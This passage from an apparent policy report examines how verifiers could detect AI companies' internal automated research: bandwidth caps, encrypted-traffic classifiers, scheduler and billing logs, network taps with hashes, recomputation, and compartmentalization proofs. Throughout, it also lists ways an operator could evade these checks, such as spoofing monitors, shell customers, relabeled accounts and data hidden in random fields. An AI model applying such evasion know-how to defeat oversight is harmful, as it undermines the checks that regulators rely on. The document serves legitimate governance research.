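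These measurements may understate the network traffic of commercial inference. The text model ran entirely on one server, so only requests and answers crossed the network, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they did not account for attention caches. A commercial service that splits reading prompts from generating answers sends up to 7.5 gigabytes a second per eight GPUs, or 750 times the limit in the example. Under a cap, the operator would have to run both stages in the same rack. It would also need disks there for the caches of agent sessions, unless the cap exempted the storage network. Agents cost several times as much to run without their caches, so a badly placed cap could make them much more expensive for customers as well as researchers.

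Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines. A limiter in the cable would be harder to defeat. They report that another group, Amodo, has prototyped limits for individual trays of a rack, using network cards with their own processors. Clymer believes that with a year's notice, governments could securely install limiters or unplug the fast cables between racks.

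Unlike a classifier, a hard limit on traffic leaving a rack has no decision rule for the operator to learn. Even an operator who knows exactly how the limit works has to send the data through it or find another path out of the rack. The verifier therefore has to inspect the building to check that no such path exists.

### Why a cap leaves research agents alone

A cap on network traffic separates large training runs from other workloads. It doesn't distinguish a research agent from a customer agent, because both read and write text and their traffic stays under the cap equally easily.

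Automated research experiments would usually pass network monitoring too, since the smaller ones in Barnett's catalog fit easily inside one rack. At their rated speed, 100 H100s would do the 10^21 FLOP that Scher cites for such an innovation in roughly three hours. The only traffic in or out of the rack would need to be code going in and logs and scores coming out. Clymer concedes that even extreme limits on traffic between racks might not slow AI research much, since developers could train many small models in parallel and send only the results between racks.

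The cap would matter at a later stage. As Scher points out, ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, so a developer eventually has to test them in a run spanning many racks, and a cap would slow or expose that run. Until then, the developer could still use the capped racks for inference and small experiments, the two halves of automated research. If it could no longer use them for large training runs, it might well assign more of them to research agents.

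### Rollouts and the delivery of new weights

Rollouts and deployed agents look alike on the chip, but network traffic may help tell them apart. After each round of training, the developer has to send new weights to the servers that generate the next rollouts. A server working for customers normally loads a model only when it starts up or when the provider releases a new version.

Clymer says developers currently update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning. For a one-terabyte model, an update every five minutes requires about 3.3 gigabytes a second for each copy, thousands of times the rate of the text traffic. The data flows mostly one way, into the servers, and arrives in equal loads at regular intervals.

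The weights could still be hard to pick out on a storage network that also carries agents' caches, since the estimate above for six copies of a model was 2 gigabytes a second. A verifier would need to measure weights and caches separately, or require the operator to keep caches within the rack. Regular loading also has innocent explanations. A provider that hosts many customers' models on the same chips will swap weights all day, and an experiment that compares several models loads each of them in turn. Repeatedly sending models of the same size to many servers at once would be harder to explain.

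Deliveries of updated weights to a server help show whether its inference is serving training. A research agent running on finished weights receives none, so the absence of deliveries doesn't indicate whether a server is doing research.

Rollouts are also the basis of the main objection to bandwidth caps. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, which the caps allow. Clymer argues that a developer could generate rollouts on its declared chips and calculate the weight updates on a small undeclared fleet. He assumes that the hidden share is 5%, which he thinks a verifier could easily miss. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. Little text would have to leave the declared site, since training can work with a small selection of the most informative rollouts.

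The reply is that the new weights still have to reach the rack. Under the stricter limit Clymer considers, 100 kilobytes a second per rack, a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take about eight hours to arrive, roughly 100 times the usual interval between updates. He doesn't think the limit would help enough. Rollouts are getting longer, so developers already update less often, and he believes a delay of several hours would reduce performance only slightly.

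His answer depends on the 3-gigabyte figure, which comes from research that split a model into 32 independent parts. Splitting a 100-gigabyte model this way would give parts of about 3 gigabytes. If a developer could not split a frontier model this way, a full terabyte would take almost four months to arrive at 100 kilobytes a second. If the developer could, each part would arrive in five minutes under the looser limit of 10 megabytes a second, and the limit would barely interfere. The dispute is based on calculations for now, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, whose small updates would also be quick to deliver.

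Clymer concludes that a cap on its own would hardly slow reinforcement learning and that a verifier would have to add at least one stricter measure. One is to erase each rack's memory every few minutes, before a new set of weights could finish arriving. The erasure would have to cover more than 99.99% of the memory, and he doubts this is practical. His other two measures, accounting for almost all of a rack's computation and recomputing a sample of its output, require recording traffic as well as counting bytes. He later added that he expected some of these measures to be prototyped within months.

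### Guessing the subject of encrypted text

The size and timing of individual packets can hint at what a conversation is about, though counting bytes cannot show this. Chat services usually send each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to each message's length, so anyone watching the connection can see how long each piece of text is and when it was sent.

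McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation's topic. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 wordings, and mixed the encrypted answers with answers to more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how rarely it flags others. The classifiers did less well on Google's and Amazon's models.

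McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting in which one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic. They estimated that for 17 models, a classifier could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the sample is too small to support it firmly. A classifier that raised no false alarms on 12,000 unrelated conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.5 per 10,000, which would produce more false alarms than there are target conversations.

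Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, applied the same kind of analysis to agents. They identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy, and distinguished five kinds of behavior, such as web search and image generation, with 94.1% accuracy. These agents were different products with different tools, whereas a verifier would often have to distinguish two uses of the same product, such as a customer's use of OpenAI's Codex and an OpenAI researcher's.

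*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the verifier's problem. It recorded 3,114 agent sessions from the user's side and tested 13 existing methods on them. The best method assigned sessions to one of five scenarios with 72.7% accuracy. Across all the methods, 35% of sessions spent assessing scientific evidence were misclassified as ordinary question answering, because both kinds of session consist of searching, reasoning and writing an answer.

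Li and colleagues' test for misuse is the nearest published analogue to telling AI research from other coding. Four of the methods caught nearly all the sessions in which an agent attacked a website, which involves distinctive network activity, but none of those in which an agent wrote malicious code, which resembles ordinary programming. Four other methods did fairly well on both. Li and colleagues suggest that agents writing malicious code repeat their attempts and change strategy more often. That may be because the models resist harmful requests, which wouldn't normally happen in AI research. The test set also contained only 20 malicious sessions.

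### Traffic that never leaves the building

A research agent inside an AI company may never send anything over the internet. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this case because it covers teams of agents whose model ran on the researchers' own server. From a team's traffic, the researchers could identify which of ten kinds of task it was doing, including research, coding, bargaining and contract analysis, with up to 90.7% accuracy. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized.

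The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% on teams of agents organized differently from those in its training data, and an operator can reorganize its agents at any time. The classifier also had to choose among only ten known tasks, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each session began and ended. In a commercial data center, a gateway may send many users' requests through the same encrypted connections, so the observer would first have to separate them.

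The same researchers identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models had produced an answer. Two of the models were versions of the same 14-billion-weight model, one with further training in scientific reasoning, and the classifier rarely confused them. This suggests a way to detect the "helpful-only" versions that companies give their own staff. But the verifier would need sample traffic from the helpful-only version, and the difference between a model that refuses some requests and one that doesn't may be smaller than the difference between the two versions in this test. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

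Countermeasures are easy to adopt, especially for agents. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in groups of five, and inserting fake packets. These lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model they singled out because the countermeasures worked poorly on it. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tried, and fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. People dislike waiting for text to appear in chunks, but no one reads an agent's output as it arrives, so an operator could send each answer in one piece. An observer would then see only the total length and the delay.

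Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms. If one agent session in ten is AI research and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of sessions of either kind, then in every 100 sessions it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag nine others. Knowing a session's subject also does not reveal its purpose. In the earlier example, the agents speeding up matrix routines for a weather forecaster and for the operator would produce similar answers in similar bursts.

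This method also conflicts with customers' privacy. McDonald and Bar Or presented it as an attack, and after they disclosed it, OpenAI and Microsoft began padding their streamed answers. To use the method, a verifier would have to ask companies to remove that protection, which would also help anyone else watching the connection.

Customers' requests normally enter the building from outside, so a verifier could compare the total text crossing the outside connection with the total reaching the inference racks. A much larger total at the racks would suggest internal use. But some customers' agents run in sandboxes that the provider hosts in the same building, and a company's staff may reach its models from offices elsewhere. The comparison would count the agents' requests as internal and the staff's as external unless the verifier knew who sent them.

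## Using scheduler records, customer accounts and token volumes

Sensors on a chip or a network cable can detect what a workload does to the hardware, but not who asked for it. The operator's records usually show who did, because a company with thousands of chips has to decide whose job runs next and whom to charge. In the earlier example, the agent working for the weather forecaster and the agent working for the operator's research team would run under different accounts, even though their computations look the same. However, the operator writes these records, so they are most useful where somebody else holds a matching copy.

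### What operators already record

Two systems, the scheduler and the gateway, keep most of the useful logs. The scheduler assigns chips to jobs and usually records each job's name, owner, priority, number of chips and running time. The gateway passes requests to the models and records each request's account, model, time, and input and output tokens. The billing system then adds up the tokens. A server that runs a language model for weeks appears in the scheduler's log as a single job, owned by the team that maintains it. The agents and customers using that server appear only in the gateway's log, so a verifier needs both logs.

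*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) uses a scheduler trace that Alibaba released from its own clusters. The trace lists each job's chip type, priority, job type, model type, number of GPUs and declared duration. That is close to what a verifier would ask for, but the job identifier is empty in 89% of the labeled records. The jobs account for only about 255 million of the 588 million GPU-hours that the machines could supply, and 347 machines never appear in the job table. These gaps may not matter in a research dataset, but a verifier would have to find out whether the missing hours were idle time or unlisted work.

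Other logs contain much less. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that advises on how to run language models on shared clusters, could identify only 903 language-model servers among 500,000 jobs recorded by Slurm, a widely used scheduler. This was because Slurm had recorded how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model ran or how many tokens it produced. Single-GPU jobs made up about 81% of demand, so a small experiment would not stand out by its size.

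The developers chose not to read the job scripts, for privacy reasons, but the scripts would have helped. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheduler that uses a language model to extract the model, dataset and training settings from each job's commands and configuration files. In one example, the command contains "train", "gpt" and the name of the Pile, a public text dataset, which is enough to identify the job as language-model training. A verifier could use the same method to tell a retailer's sales forecasts from work on language models, without relying on the job's name. The verifier would need access to customers' code, which cloud providers promise not to read.

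An owner's name is a limited guide to what a job does. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) uses group memberships to link 7,399 jobs on a university cluster to 150 users in 12 departments. Chemistry reserved 38.2% of the GPU time and computer science 4.9%. Under this method, a chemist who spent a week improving a neural network's architecture would count as chemistry. Within an AI company, ownership records could still filter out much of the unrelated internal use, for example by separating the legal department's jobs from those of the team that trains new models.

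### What cloud providers can infer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for governments to use such records to enforce AI rules. Cloud providers would act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in fighting money laundering. Providers would keep records, check customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who broke the rules. The table summarizes what the paper found providers were collecting in 2024, based on privacy policies, other public information and interviews.

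| Record | Collected in 2024? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | By some providers | By changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
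| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Unclear |

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can use the middle rows to infer roughly how much computation a large workload used, since multiplying the number of chips by hours and peak speed gives an upper limit. The provider can also infer whether the workload belongs to the design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) or deployment stage of an AI model's life. They consider these inferences feasible for very large training runs, and they propose ignoring the vast majority of workloads because these are too small to matter for frontier training.

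That filter suits their purpose but would remove most automated research. Experiments on new model designs belong to the design stage and are often small, while the agents that plan them run on inference and would count as deployment. Heim and colleagues also leave out services that sell access to ready-made models, so the proposal would not cover a customer who did AI research through such a service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly excludes computers that could not support a large training run, to reduce the cost of verification.

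Under their scheme, a customer who wants a large group of chips would declare what the chips are for. The provider would compare the declaration with an automated classification, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. The classification would still miss a customer who declared "customer agents" but ran research agents.

The scheme also depends on the provider being independent of the customer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with its own data centers is both provider and customer, and that the two sides may then collude. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower programs and the kind of supervision that bank regulators use. This is the central case for automated research, since the heaviest known users of research agents are the companies that build the models.

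Governments have required little of this so far. The US executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study called on cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained very large models, but the next administration rescinded it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies divide their compute, possibly publishing only industry totals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes current disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own metrics. It adds that the most extensive independent assessment of a company to date was meant to verify how much compute went to safety work, but this check was dropped from its scope midway.

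### Comparing tokens served with tokens billed

An operator serving only paying customers should bill for roughly as many tokens as its models process. If the models process S tokens and customers pay for B, the S − B unpaid tokens include any used by the company's own research agents.

Both counts have to follow the same rules, including on whether to count cached tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' trace of coding agents, including them makes the prompt token count about 23 times as large. Tokens also have to be counted at the servers, because many models write long reasoning that is missing from the text sent to customers. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that providers bill for this reasoning but usually return only the answer, sometimes with a summary. In one sample call, the hidden reasoning came to 2,624 tokens.

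Hidden reasoning also makes the bills easy to manipulate. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three methods for auditing token bills and found that a dishonest provider could defeat them, because the auditor could check the provider's reports only against its other reports. In the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate the reported amount of hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. The paper is about overcharging, but inflated token counts would also make the remainder look smaller, and an operator could lower its price per token so that customers paid no more than before.

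*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system that makes bills harder to falsify. The provider issues a signed receipt for each request it accepts, and the system ties the charge to the request's actual execution, including which tokens came from the cache. It can then detect bills that count a receipt twice, omit one or attribute usage to the wrong execution. Across five models, servers ran at 94.4–107.4% of their normal speed, and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing.

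TokenProv starts from accepted requests and checks that the charges match. A verifier needs to start from all the work the chips did and check that it came from requests, because an internal agent that bypasses the billing system generates no receipt to check. This requires an independent count of the work, such as the record of all network traffic that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes.

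Even accurate token counts would not expose a shell customer, a company that looks independent but buys tokens on the operator's behalf, because its bills and receipts would be genuine. Detecting the fraud would require tracing the shell's funding, which auditors and tax authorities can ask about. Mislabeling research is easier, for example by booking it under a real customer's contract, but the customer can compare the total with its own records. Splitting the work across providers is easier still. If one AI company's researchers buy agents from a competitor, the competitor has served and billed every token correctly, and the first company has no unexplained tokens in its own records.

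### Internal accounts that behave like agents

A verifier could also ignore the totals and look for internal accounts with long sessions, growing prompts, many tool calls and activity through the night. Knowing that an account is internal would do the most to identify research, because customers' coding agents show the same patterns. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. If that applies to Anthropic's own sessions, they are about as idle as the customer coding sessions that Chang and colleagues studied.

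Large companies already keep the logs that such a search would require. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. A verifier would also have to rely on software, at least for the initial search.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research to classify the tokens that its researchers' coding agents consumed. The taxonomy divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. So an operator can label its internal work in considerable detail. But OpenAI applied the labels to people it already knew were in its research organization, and it has published neither the sessions nor the classifier's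 error rate.

Heavy internal use can also be unrelated to AI research. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, and that they generated 130 billion tokens. Each agent therefore averaged about 41 tokens per second over the whole run. Any search for agent-like accounts would rank this project near the top, and a verifier would have to read some of the work to learn that it was mathematics.

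An operator could defeat the search by relabeling research accounts as customer support or product testing, or by running many people's agents under one shared account. It could also move the research to shell customers, or to accounts at several providers that each see only modest use. Heim and colleagues suggest banks' "enhanced due diligence" as a model for finding out who really controls a customer. They consider it practical because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Far more customers buy agent sessions, and such investigations could not cover a research program spread over hundreds of medium-sized accounts.

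### Sessions that share an owner with experiments

Ownership records can help link an agent to the training jobs it launches, which timing alone cannot do. The verifier takes the scheduler's log of training jobs, finds the account that submitted each one, and checks the gateway's log for agent sessions under the same account at the same time.

If a researcher's agents are active 30% of the time and the researcher's jobs start at random moments, the chance that ten jobs in a row all start while an agent is active is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. The real chance is higher because people launch jobs during working hours, when their agents are also busy. The verifier would therefore also want to see the job's results enter the agent's next prompt and a slightly changed job follow.

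If agents had separate credentials, the scheduler would record directly that an agent submitted a job, and the verifier would not have to infer it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report how much compute their agents can allocate to experiments without human approval, and whether the agents can access training runs. From such a report, the verifier would know which accounts to examine. The jobs' configuration files, if available, can show whether the experiments concern language models or sales forecasts. Together, these records can establish that agents under one owner are repeatedly training language models, which is much stronger evidence than anything the inference chips can provide.

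The match fails if either log doesn't record the owner. Logs can have gaps of this kind, and most records in Alibaba's trace, for example, lack a job identifier. An operator could also make the match fail deliberately by having a shared service submit every job. If the operator used shell customers, the logs would still match, but under another name, and the activity would look like that of a small AI developer. Experiments that only test an existing model may not appear as separate jobs. If the agents run at one provider and the experiments at another, neither company has both logs.

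### Work split across several providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) addresses splitting, but only for training. "Structuring" is a term from finance, where criminals break a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. A developer could likewise train a model in stages at different providers, train parts of it in parallel, or disguise the training as other work.

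The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that they record the chips, hours, computation and network traffic of each job, and that they know who their customers are. It also assumes that they share data on large jobs with each other or with a central body, possibly using identifiers instead of names. Finally, it assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, so a detection system succeeds if it forces the training to take three years or more.

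One algorithm then sorts jobs using three thresholds, for total arithmetic operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, one above only one or two as potential training, and one below all three as something else. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the suggested first threshold is 10^24, to catch the pieces of a split run. A second algorithm adds up the operations in a customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that run in sequence with those that run in parallel and exchange data. If the sum exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed could train a frontier model in less than three to four years, the customer is referred for inspection.

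Seferis and Fist argue that a developer cannot defeat this method by disguising a training run, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation the run needs. The one failure case they identify is training in parts that exchange almost no data. They give no error rates because they did not run the algorithms on real or simulated jobs.

The speed limit alone would probably produce many false alarms. Performing 10^26 operations in three to four years takes about 800 to 1,100 H100s at their rated speed, so the algorithm would refer any customer using more than that, even one that only serves a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer violations, and they expect few companies to be affected.

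Automated research would mostly go undetected. An experiment of 10^21 operations is a thousandth of the threshold, and eight H100s run at about a hundredth of the speed limit. Unless such an experiment uses fast links between servers, the first algorithm discards it and the second leaves it out of the total, even if the customer runs a thousand at once. The method also fails to detect the agents themselves, because they exchange little data with each other.

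A central body could instead use the same identity checks to add up a customer's small jobs and agent sessions across providers. But the assumption of fewer than ten providers would no longer hold, because many more companies can host an eight-GPU experiment than a frontier training run. Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programs could still work when development is spread over small clusters, because the people involved know what they are working on.

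### How large internal research would look

If an AI company has 1,000 researchers whose agents use an average of $3,000 of tokens per researcher every day of the year, at list prices, the annual total is about $1.1 billion. That is about 1.6% of revenue for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue. The $3,000 is an assumption, but OpenAI's median of $600 and 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of at least $940, and the heaviest users could raise it well above that.

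On these figures, a verifier whose count of served tokens was wrong by 2% could miss the whole research program. But revenue is a crude measure of token traffic. Subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use, large customers get discounts, and some revenue has nothing to do with tokens. Prices also differ between models, and an unreleased model used only by staff has no list price. The table shows how much the research agents' share of traffic depends on the relationship between revenue and traffic. The total covers researchers and paying customers, and all traffic is valued at list prices.

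| Assumption about the $70 billion | Share at $1.1 billion of internal use | Share if internal use grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use exactly what they pay for | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Customers use five times what they pay for | 0.3% | 3% |
| Only $20 billion pays for tokens | 5% | 35% |

According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 agent-workdays for each human workday in November 2026, up from 3.1 in mid-August. At that pace, the ratio would grow tenfold in about a year. Agent time is not the same as tokens, and customers' use would also grow, which would keep the share below the figure in the last column. Still, a research program that is too small to distinguish from measurement error today could become one of the largest uses of a company's inference chips.

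### What volume alone can show

Research agents are only one source of unbilled tokens. Others include free users and the company's own evaluations, which run each new model through thousands of test questions. Companies also use their models to write synthetic training data, grade answers and monitor other agents. Rollouts may be the largest source at a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Some of this work is AI research and development, but it doesn't necessarily involve a research agent, and a rule might permit it.

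The remaining traffic is therefore an upper limit on what research agents could be using. If the servers handle 100 units of traffic, and paying customers account for 55 and free users for 25, research agents can be using at most 20. A low limit would be reassuring if the counts were reliable, but a high one doesn't help the verifier much, because rollouts could account for nearly all of the remaining traffic.

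Changes in the total can mislead too. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the fall, so the total changed little. OpenAI could report the shift because it tracks allocation by model, and a verifier would need the same breakdown.

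Free use is the hardest item to verify. Paid use leaves invoices and bank records that the verifier can compare with the operator's logs, but free use leaves neither. An operator could therefore hide a large research program by reporting it as free traffic, without moving any money or involving another company. The verifier would have to establish that the free users exist and that their requests came from outside the company. Hiding research this way would be easiest for the companies that give away the most tokens.

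## Recomputing and reading a sample of the work

An operator could report its own research as free traffic because only its own logs describe that traffic. A verifier who read some of the sessions would learn more, since the text usually makes clear whether an agent is improving a language model or a sales forecast. But a dishonest operator could hand over fabricated sessions. The verifier therefore has to establish first that the record of a workload is true, meaning that this model received these inputs and produced these outputs, and then judge what the work was for. Nearly all the published engineering work addresses the first step.

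### Fixing a record of the traffic

A cryptographic hash is a short string of digits that a standard procedure calculates from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash or to recover a long file from its hash. An operator that gives a verifier the hash of a conversation therefore commits itself to that conversation without revealing it. If the operator later presents a different conversation, the hash won't match.

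A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that combines taps and hashes at the edge of a data center, just inside the point where the operator decrypts internet traffic. The gateway hashes every message in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the messages. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the matching message from the operator.

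Neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves. The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding results in parts of a message that nobody could check afterwards. Network protocols contain numbers that are supposed to be random, where a sender can hide data, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together, each committing to a value before seeing the other's. It also evens out the timing of messages, which could carry a hidden signal.

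The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost under 0.01% of the price of building the data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two prototypes, one by Ulyssean in 2025 and one by the hardware firm Amodo in 2026. Storing the data is a larger burden for the operator than hashing it. Chat services usually wrap each token they send in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a million tokens of answers, about 4.5 megabytes as plain text, could take up 200 megabytes in the archive.

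The position of the taps determines whether they capture research agents. The gateway design focuses on traffic that serves outside customers. A company's own agents may never send traffic through the gateway, because the model, the software that runs the agents and the sandboxes can all be in one building. The results may stay inside too, for example when an agent speeds up a matrix routine for a training run in the same data center. To record such an agent's prompts, the verifier needs taps on the connections to the inference racks, which the design permits as an alternative.

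Cankaya considers taps inside the data center much harder than taps at its edge because the links inside are so fast, and expects operators to introduce the inside taps in phases. But agents' prompts and answers don't travel over the fastest links, so a verifier who only wants to read what agents are doing could leave tapping those links for later.

### Running the sample again

The verifier waits until the hashes have arrived and then picks some at random. The operator has to commit to every message before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't prepare good answers for those alone. If the operator falsifies records on a large scale, even a small sample will probably include a false one.

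Recomputation means running a recorded piece of work again to check that it produces the recorded output. The operator supplies the prompt, the model weights, the serving code and the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices among likely next tokens. A second set of chips runs the model and compares the result with the record.

The two outputs don't always match, even when everyone is honest. Chips round after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On a busy server, the order can depend on which other conversations share the batch. Occasionally the difference changes a token, and with it all the text that follows. An operator could blame real cheating on rounding, or hide data by choosing among the tokens that rounding makes plausible. Serving software that fixes the order of operations removes the problem, and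 the slowdown seems acceptable. DeepSeek reports a minimal loss of speed, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%. Without such software, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches.

The acceptable number of mismatches depends on the purpose of the check. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer wants recomputation to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01% before relying on it to slow training, because such messages could carry training data or weight updates. Clymer knows of no prototype that reaches this level. A verifier who only wants to know what a session was about needs much less precision, because a few words changed by rounding would rarely hide the topic.

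Recomputation takes more extra compute for agents than for chat, because the original server took most of each agent prompt from its cache and the verifier has no cache. Checking the median step in Zhu and colleagues' trace on its own would mean reading about 137 times as many tokens as the original server processed. Checking a whole session at once takes less compute, because the final prompt contains the model's earlier outputs, and a single reading pass over it can test, token by token, whether the model would have written them. Chips use slightly different routines for reading and generating, so the verifier must again allow some tolerance. Where the agent's software has summarized the history, each stretch between summaries needs its own pass. This all applies equally to research agents and customer agents.

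A successful rerun shows that the declared program turns the declared input into the declared output. Baker and colleagues point out that a false declaration might also pass this test, and propose adding constraints that only true declarations meet. For inference, the operator might have to show that it produced the values at certain times or in a certain order, or that the model has a declared training history. Their other examples, such as starting from verifiably random weights, apply only to training. They say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. None of these constraints would expose a shell customer, because its sessions ran at the declared time and on the declared model.

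Taps also miss work whose inputs and outputs never pass through them. Clymer's alternative to very precise recomputation is a proof that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation or memory. Accounting for arithmetic alone would be difficult on inference chips, because a server that is only generating text typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The operator would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations to show that nothing else was running.

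### Whose chips do the recomputing

In the trusted variant, the chips belong to the verifier, who can examine the weights and the code and be sure of what ran. Even then, by Rice's theorem, no automatic test can perfectly determine what an arbitrary program does, so the two sides would have to restrict the form of permitted programs or accept some errors in telling training from inference.

The operator has to let a rival's computer handle its secrets. Physical isolation might limit leaks from that computer to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, leaking a trillion-byte model would take 250 years, but leaking a 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. Automated research produces secrets like that training method.

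In the untrusted variant, the operator recomputes on its own chips. The verifier sees only hashes, which it compares with the hashes from the taps, and can check outward properties such as the size of the inputs and outputs. The secrets stay with the operator, but because the verifier can't read the session, it learns nothing from a successful check about what the session was for.

The best-known proposal for combining these methods is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A is the group's recommendation for how the US and China could delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive in the scenario, to 2040. Its verification scheme removes the fast network between racks, limits what the remaining network can carry, wipes the racks' memory at intervals, and taps the traffic. Servers that the verifier trusts then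 recompute a sample of the work and accept an output only if approved code and approved model weights reproduce it. The scheme is meant to keep monitored chips on inference. Plan A treats zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation for now.

Much of the equipment does not exist yet. *Fides* (2026), an open-source software testbed for the scheme, cites Amodo's assessment that six of the 17 engineering tasks involved had not started and seven were not on track. (The grades it lists add up to 18, so the exact numbers are doubtful.) In a first test of memory wiping, clearing a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping disks out of the racks might shorten the wipe to less than an hour.

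Recomputation under Plan A would catch an operator that ran an unapproved model but not a research agent running on an approved one, since the approved weights and code reproduce everything the agent wrote. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether the plan does enough to slow research. One argued that controls on big data centers would not stop researchers from finding and publishing an algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware. Another replied that the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Those attempts have to rely on something other than recomputation.

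### Compartmentalization

Untrusted recomputation is useful only if some outward property separates permitted work from prohibited work. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a property. Suppose the operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. It then divides all the traffic of its data center into pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y. The workload is compartmentalized if every pair meets three limits:

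- x is smaller than some size a;
- y is smaller than some size b;
- computing y from x, starting from the fixed weights and code, takes at most c operations.

Ordinary inference meets the limits easily. A million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes, and the answer depends on no other input, however many other customers the model has served. Training cannot meet the limits, because its result depends on all the data processed so far. To reproduce a model trained on a trillion tokens (a small run by current standards), a verifier would need a million times as much input as for the million-token request, and correspondingly more computation. Cutting the run into short steps would not solve this, because each step starts from the weights and running averages left by the previous one. For a very large current model, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, between five and ten million times the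 size of the inference input. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their checks while running frontier training, even with algorithms designed to get around the checks.

A research agent's calls satisfy the property as easily as a customer's do. The median agent step in Zhu and colleagues' trace needs about 0.24 megabytes of input, an eighth of what the million-token request needs. Compaction caps the history in each call, so an unattended agent that works for four days comes no closer to the limit than one that works for an hour. Reuter and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't interfere with inference, so it doesn't interfere with the thinking part of automated research either.

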